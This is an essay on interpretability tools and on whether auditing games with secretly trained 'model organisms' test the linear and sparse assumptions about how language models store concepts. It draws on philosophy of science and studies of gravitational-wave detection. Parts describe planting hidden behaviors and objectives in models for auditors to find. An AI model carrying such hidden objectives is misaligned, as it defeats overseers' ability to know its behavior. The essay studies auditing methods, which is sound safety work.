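# Behavioral tests of interpretability and the linear and sparse assumptions of its tools

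## Hidden-behavior audits, behavior forecasts and the tools they grade

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Most of it now concerns large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers often judge a tool for looking inside these models by whether an investigator who uses it finds a behavior that somebody secretly trained into a model, or by whether it helps anyone forecast what the model will do on new inputs. Several of the best-known tools also rely on assumptions about the form in which models store concepts. It is not obvious how far the results of these practical tests are evidence for or against those assumptions.

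Suppose a team receives a model that colleagues have secretly trained to bring up submarines whenever a conversation turns to military matters. The team examines it with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a sum of a few components. A component linked to submarines is often active where nobody mentioned the sea, and the team correctly identifies the habit. Someone then concludes that the model must store its concepts the way the tool represents them, as a sum of a few directions.

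The search is a made-up example, but Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) did train models to have the habit in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They also describe a real exercise from 2025 in which Samuel Marks and colleagues hid an objective in a model, and teams used SAEs, among other techniques, to find it.

The tool's success shows only that it was useful on that model. To conclude that the model stores its concepts in a particular way, we must also assume that the tool would have failed, or at least done worse, if the model had stored them differently. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, an early demonstration of SAEs on a language model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) left open whether models really consist of the components SAEs find or whether these are a convenient description after the fact. They leaned toward the first answer because they found similar components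 in different models.

### Activations and the two assumptions

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each token position it maintains a vector of numbers called the residual stream, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes as a shared memory for all the layers. Each layer adds something to this vector, and at the last layer it determines the prediction of the next token. An activation, written *h* below, is the vector that a model computes at a given layer and position. In the largest version of GPT-2, it has 1,600 entries. A direction is a fixed pattern across the entries, and an activation can contain more or less of it.

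The linear assumption holds that a model stores a concept as a direction and combines concepts by addition:

h ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(h) dᵢ

Here *b* is a constant vector (the bias), each *dᵢ* is a direction of length one that is fixed across inputs, and *fᵢ(h)* is a nonnegative number measuring how strongly feature *i* is active. "Feature" is the usual word for such a candidate concept. In this picture, the activation for a French sentence about submarines has one term for French and another for submarines. Translating the sentence into English replaces the first term and leaves the second unchanged.

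The sparse assumption is that nearly all the *fᵢ(h)* are zero for any one activation, though the list of possible features may be very long. Bricken and colleagues decomposed the activations of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features, but only a few of them should be active on any given token.

The equation alone is a weak claim, because if the coefficients may take either sign, any 512 independent directions can rebuild every 512-number vector exactly, including random noise. With more directions than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to write the same activation. Sparsity narrows the choice, and as Bricken and colleagues explain, it is the only reason anyone can hope to recover thousands of coefficients from 512 numbers. The linear and sparse assumptions therefore tend to appear together, although they are logically separate and some tools need only the linear one. The linear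 assumption also has weaker versions. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, cites an argument that the evidence supports linear storage for only some features.

An SAE turns both assumptions into a training procedure. Its encoder computes each *fᵢ(h)* by taking a weighted sum of the activation's entries, adding a constant and setting negative results to zero. Its decoder then forms the reconstruction ĥ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(h) dᵢ. Training adjusts both parts to minimize

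L(h) = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(h)

over a large collection of activations. The first term measures the error of the reconstruction. The second charges a price, set by λ, for every unit of feature activity, and this is where the sparse assumption enters. The linear assumption is easier to miss. Squared error would accept a reconstruction of any form, so the assumption lies inside ĥ, which the decoder can only build as a weighted sum of fixed directions. Work from 2026 such as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses this two-part loss.

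Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, stress that neither term rewards features that make sense to a human reader. People or other models label each feature afterward by looking at the inputs on which it is most active. The penalty also pushes coefficients toward zero, so a standard SAE systematically underestimates how active its features are, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) describe in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*.

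Each encoder design adds its own assumptions. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) showed in *Projecting Assumptions* that the standard design works best if a flat boundary separates each concept from the rest. The TopK variant drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest coefficients. It assumes that concepts differ in angle and that each occupies the same number of dimensions.

### How the tools work

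All the tools below are white-box tools, which read or change a model's activations, gradients or weights. A black-box tool uses only the model's inputs and outputs, as when an auditor asks the model questions.

An investigator using an SAE picks some token positions and gets back a list of the features active there, with their labels. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent could choose up to 32 positions per request and received the 15 most active features at each. The investigation's success depends on whether a telling feature exists and whether its label is right.

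The logit lens is simpler and needs no training. A model makes its prediction by multiplying its last activation by a fixed matrix with one row per vocabulary token, which gives each token a score. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) applied the same multiplication to activations from the middle layers and found that the top-scoring tokens often looked like sensible early guesses. Each row of the matrix is a fixed direction, so the lens is linear by construction, but it does not require sparsity. It works only if the middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one. As nostalgebraist noted, a model could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes but rotate its vectors at every layer, which would make the lens useless.

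A steering vector changes activations during generation. To make one, researchers can average the difference between the activations of a fine-tuned model (one that received extra training) and those of its original. They then add a scaled copy of that vector *v* to the residual stream while the model writes:

h → h + α ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

The number α sets the strength of the addition. If the text shifts toward some topic, the vector probably relates to that topic. The method assumes that the same addition has a similar effect in many contexts, which is the linear assumption in practical form.

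A linear probe is a small classifier for activations. Researchers gather activations from texts with known labels, such as true and false statements, and fit a weight vector *w* and a constant *c* so that, for an activation *h*, *w·h + c* is positive for one label and negative for the other. The need for labels makes probes hard to use when the aim is to find a behavior nobody has named. Bau Lab, a research group, also writes in an online chapter that a probe's result may not reflect how the model works on its original task. A model may never use some of the information that a probe can detect in its activations.

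Activation oracles replace the fixed formula with a second language model. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) insert activations from the model under study into the oracle's residual stream at placeholder tokens, alongside a plain-English question, such as whether the text expresses a positive sentiment. They trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no classification, and guessing the words before or after the ones that produced the activation. The insertion is an addition, but the deep non-linear network that follows could in principle decode a concept stored as a curve or as an interaction between several quantities. Researchers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they know, so they can't be sure that its skill will carry over to other questions.

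Natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) do not need known answers. In the version described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), one copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* and writes a short English text *z*. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor (AR), turns that text back into a vector. Training minimizes the average of ‖h − AR(z)‖², the same squared error as in an SAE, with an English text in place of the coefficients and a language model in place of the weighted sum. Unlike the explanations from SAEs and the logit lens, those from NLAs are therefore not limited to sums of items from a fixed vocabulary. The objective does not require readable text, so the researchers first trained both parts on written summaries and then penalized the verbalizer for drifting from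 that style.

Their NLAs recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variance in activations. The NLAs' output also included made-up details, such as the name of a particular king when the text mentioned only his dynasty. Šekrst and Geld object to using reconstruction as the criterion, because a text may contain enough information to identify an activation while misdescribing what it does in the model.

Gradient attribution measures how sensitive an output is to each part of the input. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, used it on models that answer yes or no on the basis of ten named fields, such as the attributes of a car for sale. Write *g(x)* for the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". For a small change δ in the numbers that encode the input,

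g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ

and the gradient ∇g(x) records how fast the gap moves with each of those numbers. Adding up its size over the tokens of a field gives that field a score.

The approximation assumes only that the model's function is approximately linear near each input, which is different from assuming that concepts are directions. Suppose an answer depends on the product of two quantities, *u* and *v*. The slope with respect to *u* equals *v*, so its size and sign vary between inputs. The gradient is correct on each input, but no single direction sums up the influence of *u* across inputs. Getting fixed directions from gradients requires averaging. Gurnee and colleagues' Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, averages the effect of an earlier activation on later ones over a thousand prompts, producing one matrix per layer and one direction per token.

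| Tool | Linear assumption | Sparse assumption | What else it presupposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Yes, in the decoder | Yes, in the penalty or the cap on active features | Labels that fit the features |
| Logit lens | Yes, one direction per token | No | Middle layers share the last layer's coordinates |
| Steering vector | Yes, one addition works across contexts | No | A comparison that isolates the concept |
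| Linear probe | In part: a flat boundary separates the labels | No | Labels chosen in advance |
| Activation oracle | No, the reader is non-linear | No | Skill on known questions carries over to unknown ones |
| Natural-language autoencoder | No, both halves are non-linear | No | Text that suffices to rebuild an activation also describes it |
| Gradient attribution | No, local linearity only | No | Small changes to an input show what matters in it |

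The entries for oracles and NLAs apply when the tool receives an ordinary activation. Researchers sometimes give it the fine-tuned model's activation minus the original model's instead. This difference isolates what fine-tuning changed only if the change is simply added to the original activation. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues used such differences in one of their audits, and *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explores using them with NLAs.

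### Auditing games and forecasts

A behavioral test scores a tool only by what its user finds or predicts about a model's behavior, not by the properties of the tool's output. The best-known kind is the auditing game. Researchers plant a behavior in a model through training, and the trained model is called a model organism. The training recipe, meaning the data and training method, can use chat transcripts that display the behavior or invented documents that describe it. Auditors, who may be people or AI agents, then investigate the model without knowing what was planted, and a judge who does know scores their answer.

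Audits should judge a tool by its uplift, the gain over the same auditor working without it. The comparison has to be fair. Zhong and colleagues warn that if ordinary questioning already brings out the behavior, an apparent gain from a white-box tool may come from better questioning.

Some scores in this literature look like results of such a game but are not. For oracles and steering, Szablewski and colleagues had a language model that did not know the planted behavior guess what it was, and a separate judge graded the guess. For the logit lens, they summed the probability that the tool's output gave to words related to the behavior. This sum describes the tool's output, and computing it requires already knowing the behavior.

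In a forecast, researchers study a model, predict what it will do on inputs they have not tried, and then run it to check. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained small networks on data that fit two different rules equally well. They examined the networks on familiar inputs and predicted which rule each would follow on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, a kind absent from the training data, where the rules disagree. Zhong and colleagues gave an agent ten of a model's decisions and asked it to predict the other ninety. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues asked an agent to judge whether a given edit to the prompt would change a natural behavior, one that arose in ordinary training without being planted. The agent could read activations but not alter them or the prompt, because intervening could come close to running the experiment it was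 supposed to predict.

### Agreement among tools that share an assumption

Suppose the team with the submarine model had tried to support its conclusion with more tools. A linear probe finds a direction for submarines. A steering vector that points in almost the same direction makes the model talk about submarines, and the logit lens, applied to that vector, returns "submarine" and "navy". This agreement makes it more likely that the direction concerns submarines and not, say, water.

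Agreement between tools is much weaker evidence that a direction is the right sort of object to look for. A probe returns a direction even if the concept lies along a curve, because a direction is all it can return. Several such tools can find the straight line that best fits the curve and so agree closely. Their agreement would be unsurprising whether or not the concept is a direction, so it does little to show that it is one. Hindupur and colleagues state the general point strongly, writing that an SAE "determines what can be seen at all".

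This is why outcome-based tests are appealing. The judge in an auditing game checks whether the auditor gave the right answer, such as "submarines", without having to assume that the model represents concepts as directions. Auditors with an SAE, an oracle or no tool are all scored on the same scale, so an auditor misled by a tool's picture of the model can score lower than one with a different tool or none.

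But the scale directly measures usefulness. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* separates the claim that a certain internal space exists in models from the claim that the Jacobian lens helps with audits. Li and colleagues connect this distinction to a dispute in the philosophy of science between realists, who take the entities in a successful theory to exist, and instrumentalists, who ask only for good predictions. Li and colleagues place their own forecasts on the instrumentalist side. An SAE that split a curved concept into several straight pieces would misdescribe how the model stores it, but could still show an auditor the word "submarine".

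## What it takes for a test to be independent of an assumption

An auditor's score can depend on the linear assumption even though the judge never looks at a direction or a feature. This could happen, for example, if everyone who plants behaviors does it in a way that happens to leave a direction in the model. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about the general problem of what makes methods that give the same answer separate pieces of evidence.

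### Agreement among different methods

The biologist Richard Levins raised the question in 1966 about mathematical models of animal populations. Every such model contains false simplifications, so a modeler can't be sure whether a result comes from the biology or from a simplification. Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways, an idea he summed up as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". If the models all lead to the same result, the result is "robust".

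Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended the idea to experiments, instruments and the senses. We take a table to be real largely because its edges are in roughly the same place by sight and by touch, and few illusions could fool both senses in the same way. The arithmetic is simple. If each of *m* methods has a probability *p₀* of going wrong, and they go wrong independently, the probability that all of them do so together is

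p = p₀ᵐ

If three methods each give a wrong result one time in five, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together less than one time in a hundred. But if they all go wrong for the same reason, the probability stays at one in five, and adding more methods of the same kind doesn't lower it.

Wimsatt's main example of this failure comes from the dispute over group selection, the idea that natural selection acts on whole groups as well as on individuals. Almost all of twelve mathematical models, some by biologists sympathetic to the idea and others by skeptics, predicted that group selection would rarely matter. Then Michael Wade bred flour beetles in the laboratory and found that group selection could overpower opposing individual selection. He went on to identify five unrealistic assumptions in the models, each of which weakened group selection. One amounted to assuming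 that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they produce new groups. Every model contained at least three of the five assumptions, and five models contained them all. The models' agreement had looked impressive because they differed in so many other respects.

The probe, the steering vector and the logit lens that all point to submarines are in a similar position to the twelve models, because all three can only return directions. Wade's experiment could contradict the models because nobody had built the beetles to fit them. But researchers do build model organisms, so it is less clear that an auditing game could contradict the tools in the same way.

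### What the methods may have in common

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, objected that Levins's method could not make models independent even in principle, because it requires them all to share a biological assumption. If one of the models is true, any result they all share must be true, but usually we know that all of them are false or don't know whether any is true. Their agreement may then reflect only what they have in common, and not be evidence about the world.

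Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, replied that this treats each model as a single unit, when we may have good reason to believe some of its parts. Their example is Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry gathers in one region. Some of its assumptions describe the mechanism the economist cares about: large factories are more efficient, goods are costly to transport, and some workers can move. Others only make the mathematics manageable. For example, Krugman supposed that a fraction of every shipment melts away like an iceberg, which saved him from modeling a transport industry. Later economists replaced this with a linear transport cost and also changed the formula for consumers' preferences. The main result still held, so it probably does not depend on the iceberg assumption.

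On this account, it is enough for the models' convenient falsehoods to be independent of one another, even if the whole models are not. This means we have no reason to expect two of the falsehoods to cause the same error. Margherita Harris later argued that even this condition fails, because deriving a result from one model makes us expect it from any other model with the same core. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* concedes the point but still defends the method's value.

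Kuorikoski and colleagues argue that the agreement strengthens the link between the core mechanism and the result, but has no value if we had no grounds for believing in the mechanism to begin with. For these tools, the core is the linear assumption, and the convenient details include the size of the sparsity penalty, the choice of layer and the training data. If researchers vary those details and still find the submarine direction, it is probably not an artifact of the penalty. This supports the claim that if the model stores concepts as directions, one of them is for submarines, but it doesn't support the assumption that the model stores concepts that way.

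The dispute continues. In the forthcoming *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, Lehtinen answers a 2025 objection by McLoone, Orzack and Sober. They point out that when a result follows from a model, the fact that it follows is a logical truth, and in standard probability theory learning a logical truth can't change how probable anything is. Lehtinen responds with rules for reasoners who do not already know every logical consequence of their beliefs. He also argues that the result of an experiment, unlike the result of a derivation, is an observation, so agreement among experiments can directly support a claim about the world. Behavioral tests are experiments, so the complaint that they only explore our own models does not apply to them, but the problem of shared assumptions still does.

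### Ruling out a rival explanation

Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) abandons independence as the criterion. His example is the jittering motion that the botanist Robert Brown saw in 1827 in pollen grains in water under a microscope. Brown first suspected that the motion was peculiar to the pollen of one plant, so he tried other plants. He then wondered whether it came from some vital force in living matter, so he tried ground minerals, and the particles still moved. Albert Einstein explained the motion in 1905 as the effect of molecules striking the particles, and the physicist Jean Perrin later cited the long series of experiments as evidence for movements within the liquid.

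These experiments were far from independent. They used the same sort of liquid, the same way of suspending particles and similar lighting, so anyone who learned that one was misleading would have had reason to distrust the others. Schupbach explains why the series was still good evidence. Each new experiment could rule out an explanation that the earlier ones had not, such as a vital force, which might move pollen but would not move stone.

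He also puts this in terms of probability. Let *H* be the favored explanation, *H′* a rival, *C* every other possibility, and *E* the earlier results. A new result *R* discriminates between the two explanations if it is nearly certain given *H* and nearly impossible given *H′*. When the explanations exclude each other,

P(H | E, R) / P(H | E) ≈ [P(H)P(E | H) + P(H′)P(E | H′) + P(C)P(E | C)] / [P(H)P(E | H) + P(C)P(E, R | C)]

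The numerator includes the rival's term and the denominator does not, so the ratio is greater than one and *H* becomes more probable. The increase is larger if the rival was plausible at the start and fitted the earlier results well, and very small if nobody took the rival seriously.

Lehtinen objects that we can be nearly certain of a new result in advance only when the new test differs trivially from the old ones. That is a fair objection to the extreme probabilities, but a weaker version of the idea holds. A test that makes a rival explanation less probable without eliminating it still supports the favored explanation, though less strongly.

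Linear tools might agree only because they would return a direction whatever the model contained. Another linear tool can't rule that out. An auditing game might, since an auditor who follows a meaningless direction will probably give a wrong answer. The game can't as easily rule out that the concept is stored along a curve, because a straight approximation may be good enough to give the auditor the right word.

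Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts Schupbach's account for experiments like Perrin's but doubts that it fits many comparisons between models. A person's weight only partly explains the reading on a bathroom scale, because the scale must also work. Similarly, the linear assumption alone does not explain why an auditor with an SAE succeeded, because the SAE also had to have a suitable, correctly labeled feature.

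### Artificial signals in gravitational-wave detectors

Physicists disagreed about planted targets long before anyone planted behaviors in language models. In 1969 Joseph Weber reported that large metal bars had detected gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. To compare the detectors, researchers used short electrical pulses to shake the bars roughly as they expected a wave would. The critics' method of data analysis detected these pulses much better than Weber's did. Weber replied that real waves might have a different shape that his method would detect better.

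The sociologist Harry Collins, who had interviewed many of the participants, examined this answer in *Changing Order* (1985). He argued that calibrating a detector with an artificial signal presupposes that the signal affects it in nearly the same way as a real one. At the time, nobody had a confirmed gravitational wave to compare with the artificial signal. Collins called the resulting circle the experimenters' regress. We need a good detector to find out whether there are waves, but we can't tell whether a detector is good until we know whether it should be finding waves. Calibration appears to break the circle by assuming in advance what a wave is like.

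Allan Franklin, a physicist and historian of physics, replied in 1994. He agreed that calibration had not been decisive in this case, but argued that the physicists still had good reasons to reject Weber's claim. The critics had analyzed their own data with Weber's preferred method as well as their usual one. If their usual method had been missing real waves, Weber's should have found them, but it found none. Weber had also reported simultaneous signals at his detector and one in another laboratory, but because of a mix-up over time zones, the recordings were actually about four hours apart. A colleague had also found an error in one of his computer programs. On Franklin's account, physicists rejected the claim because of all these arguments together.

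Collins seems right about what calibration presupposes, and Franklin seems right that researchers can examine that presupposition. Running Weber's analysis on the critics' data was the kind of test Schupbach describes, because it addressed the rival explanation that the critics' method worked only on artificial pulses. In an auditing game, the planted behavior plays the role of the electrical pulse. The game shows how well a tool finds the sort of behavior researchers plant, and applying that result to natural behaviors requires a separate argument that they are similar.

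A later exercise in the field was even closer to an auditing game. LIGO, which has two detectors in the United States, and Virgo, which has one in Italy, measure tiny changes in the distance between mirrors. A small team was allowed to imitate a passing wave by secretly moving the mirrors, which is called a blind injection. The other scientists knew that this might happen, but not when. On September 16, 2010, software flagged a strong signal within minutes, and the collaborations alerted astronomers to point telescopes at its apparent source. The signal looked like two dense objects spiraling into each other, and it was nicknamed the "Big Dog" because it seemed to come from the direction of Canis Major. The collaborations analyzed it for about six months, estimated that noise would produce such an event less than once in 7,000 years, and drafted a paper announcing it. In March 2011 they opened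 the sealed record and learned that the signal was a blind injection.

This was strong evidence that the scientists and their software could find a signal of that kind in real noise and judge how unlikely a false alarm was. Because the scientists did not know the answer, they could not adjust the analysis to produce it. The test was not evidence that gravitational waves exist or have the expected shape, because the injection team had calculated the signal from general relativity and produced it by pushing the detectors' mirrors. One of the main searches compared the data with a library of signals calculated from the same theory. A second search looked for any burst of energy that appeared in several detectors at once. It assumed much less about the signal's shape, so its success is better evidence that the collaborations could also have found something unexpected. Testing the predicted shape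 required a real wave, and the first confirmed one, in September 2015, agreed with the prediction.

Auditors in a blind auditing game have the same protection against fooling themselves. This protection doesn't extend to how the target was made, because an auditor who doesn't know the planted behavior can still benefit from some feature common to everything researchers plant.

### Four places where an assumption can enter

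An assumption can affect a behavioral test through the planted target, the tool, the scorer, or the inference that someone draws from the result.

A test can depend on the linear assumption most directly through its target, the behavior the tool is supposed to find. Narrow fine-tuning, which trains a model on only one kind of behavior, often leaves a direction in the activations that simple tools can read. A linear tool can then succeed even if most of the model's ordinary concepts are not directions. Natural behaviors avoid this problem, but the judge may not know the right answer for them.

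A tool's assumptions affect what it can miss. Wimsatt gives an example from space photography. Scientists improved pictures of Mars by combining many images, which averaged out random noise and brought out whatever stayed in place. The moon Deimos moved between images, so the processing removed it as noise. The scientists could recover it by adjusting the software because they already knew it was there. An auditor searching for an unknown behavior has no such reason to adjust a tool. The choice of tools to compare also matters, because if an SAE and a probe both need directions, a difference between their scores may reflect their labels or training data, but it is little evidence of whether directions are the right things to look for.

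A scorer can introduce an assumption even if it never sees the tool. Many judges accept a short description, such as "the model brings up submarines". Suppose a model does this when the user sounds either hurried or formal, but not both. No weighted sum of one number for haste and one for formality can pick out the right cases, although the model could represent the combination with its own direction. A lenient judge would probably give full marks to an auditor who answers "submarines", even though that answer omits the condition, which is the part that could help to distinguish a linear account from a non-linear one. A strict judge creates a different problem, because researchers then have to choose behaviors that fit into a short sentence. Zhong and colleagues avoided the need for a sentence by scoring predictions of individual decisions.

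The inference also depends on the premise from the submarine example, that the tool would have done worse if its assumption were false. A fair target and a neutral judge don't establish that premise. Someone who cares only about usefulness, as an instrumentalist does about forecasts, doesn't need it.

### What a failure shows

Failures are also hard to interpret. If an auditor finds nothing with a tool that assumes directions, it does not follow that the model has no direction to find. The French physicist Pierre Duhem explained why in 1906. A hypothesis yields a prediction only together with other premises, such as those about the instruments. When the prediction fails, at least one premise is false, but we cannot deduce which one from the failure alone.

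An auditor who uses an SAE might miss the submarine habit because the model stores it in some non-linear form. But the same failure could occur in an entirely linear model if the SAE had too few features to include one for submarines, the feature's label read "water", the auditor looked at the wrong tokens, or the judge rejected "naval vehicles" as too vague.

The philosopher Clark Glymour, whom Wimsatt discusses, proposed testing as many hypotheses as possible in as many ways as possible. Two tests count as different if they rely on different hypotheses. For the failed audit, this means changing one thing at a time, such as giving the auditor corrected labels for the same features. If the auditor then succeeds, the labels were a large part of the problem, and the original failure was not evidence against the linear assumption. If better labels, more features and a wider choice of tokens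 all make no difference, but a non-linear tool finds the habit, the linear assumption becomes a much more likely cause of the failure.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the target. Suppose we give the linear assumption a probability of 0.5 before the test, and that an auditor with a linear tool has a 0.8 chance of success if it is true. Write *A* for the assumption and *S* for success. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

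P(A | S) = P(S | A)P(A) / [P(S | A)P(A) + P(S | not A)P(not A)]

The calculation also needs P(S | not A), the chance of success if the assumption is false. If the target is easy for linear tools even when the assumption is false, this chance might be 0.7. A success then raises the probability of the assumption to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.35), or about 0.53. If linear tools would usually fail on the target unless the assumption were true, the chance might be 0.2, and the same success raises the probability to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10), or 0.80.

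| Illustrative target | Chance of success if the assumption is false | Probability of the assumption after a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for linear tools in any case | 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Hard for linear tools unless the assumption is true | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

If the assumption is true, the auditor is equally successful in both rows, and the tool may be worth having in both. But the successes provide very different amounts of evidence about the model's internals. A success on the easy target multiplies the odds in favor of the assumption by 8/7, compared with 4 for a success on the hard target, so it would take eleven easy successes to outweigh one hard one.

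Even that overstates the evidence from the easy targets, because it treats the eleven successes as independent. If researchers planted all eleven behaviors with the same training recipe, and that recipe always leaves a direction, the later successes add hardly anything to the first. Wimsatt's problem arises here too, except that the models share a training recipe rather than an assumption.

To estimate directly how often linear tools find a planted behavior that is stored non-linearly, researchers would need models that they knew stored it that way.

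## Evidence for and against linear and sparse representation

It would hardly matter whether an auditing game could expose a failure of the linear or sparse assumption if models always stored concepts as directions and only a few were ever active together. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the linear assumption, that models represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some this way. One good counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak version is almost impossible to refute because other features could still be directions. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name one model, layer, feature and set of inputs, and to specify whether the model uses the representation or merely forms it.

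### What probes and steering show

A small model trained on records of the board game Othello stores the state of the board linearly, with each stone marked as belonging either to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues reported that linear probes for "my stone" and "your stone" were right 99 percent of the time in a middle layer. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time, so testing only for color might have suggested non-linear storage.

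Steering provides evidence about whether a model uses a direction. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues increased the activity of a single SAE feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began writing about the Golden Gate Bridge. Other researchers have found directions for sentiment, truthfulness and refusal that change the matching behavior. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons to expect such directions. Networks do much of their computing with weighted sums, which can easily use a concept stored as a direction. They also repeatedly rescale their activations, which preserves directions better than lengths. The paper still concludes that the strong version is "almost certainly false" for language models.

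Linear probes are weaker evidence of linear representation than their accuracy suggests. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed pairs of numbers through a fixed random transformation and then through a small network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly, even without training the network. But in wide networks, the two numbers explained only about 20 percent of the variation in the activations without training, compared with 99 percent after training with a strong penalty on large weights. Six pretrained vision models fell between these two figures.

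A low score on the reversed test is compatible with the linear assumption, because a model that stores thousands of concepts as directions can give each only a small share of the variation. But the untrained network shows that a probe can succeed even when the model has learned nothing about the concept.

### Circuits of a few hundred neurons

The best recent evidence for sparsity comes from a model's own neurons, without an SAE. Each layer of a language model contains an MLP, a block with thousands of neurons. Each neuron's activation scales a fixed vector, and the MLP adds the scaled vectors to the residual stream, so the neurons provide a set of directions that needs no separate training.

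Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many of these neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". They used 300 pairs of sentence openings in which the subject or another noun changed between singular and plural. They used a gradient method to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms. They then kept the neurons with the highest estimates and set all the others to their average activation. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the difference, and setting just those 200 to their averages nearly eliminated it.

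The SAE features tested did no better for the same number of components. Earlier comparisons had favored SAEs partly because they used the MLP's output, which mixes the contributions of all the neurons. Circuits built from entries of that output had to be about 100 times larger.

Arora and colleagues also studied how a model answers when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states.

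The result shows that few neurons matter for one task. This is slightly different from the sparse assumption behind SAEs, which is that few features are active at all, including those irrelevant to the task. The result also comes from short, simple prompts. Still, these neurons were trained without a sparsity penalty, so a penalty can't explain why so few were enough.

### Days of the week

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known counterexample to the idea that each concept has one direction. They grouped SAE directions that pointed in similar ways, then rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In the rebuilt activations from GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months each formed a circle in calendar order.

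To find out whether models use the circles, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral solved 31 of 49 problems about days and 125 of 144 about months. The researchers fitted a probe that placed day number α at the point

(cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7)

and then moved the activation to another day's point, with everything outside the circle's plane set to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 had the circles too but solved only 8 of the 49 problems about days, so a model can have a neat shape without being able to calculate with it.

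A circular representation of the days of the week mildly violates the linear assumption. No single direction identifies the day, but two are enough because the circle lies in a plane. Engels and colleagues accept that their features are linear in this wider sense.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) changed the interpretation of the circles. It found that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, which later layers convert to February, rather than by moving around the calendar. When the researchers copied part of the activation from a question about months into an ordinary addition prompt, the model gave the sum of the two numbers more than 60 percent of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of those in one layer's MLP, did most of that layer's adding. Switching them off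 reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent. The computation is therefore sparse in neurons but not one-dimensional, since these neurons represent the sum as positions on several circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10.

The weekday circle may not be a continuous ring. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Tuesday" shifted the activation toward Monday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured such shifts at about 6 degrees or less, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighboring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move out of the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. When a prompt left it unclear which of two days was meant, the activation usually moved inward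 along one day's spoke instead of settling between the two.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, reported that distances along such curves match distances between the model's predictions. Gupta and colleagues saw the smooth change only when they steered close to the output. Steering in an early layer produced jumps from one day to the next. Seven spokes are close to what the linear and sparse assumptions together predict, which is one direction for each day, usually with only one active at a time.

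### Sequences stored by magnitude

A more serious exception comes from much smaller networks. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) describes recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, trained to memorize a list of tokens and repeat it. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, stored the token at each position at a different magnitude instead of in a different direction. Decimal digits work similarly, since a 3 can mean three, thirty or three hundred depending on its place. The researchers compare this to an onion, because the positions form layers at different distances from the center and any direction cuts across several of them.

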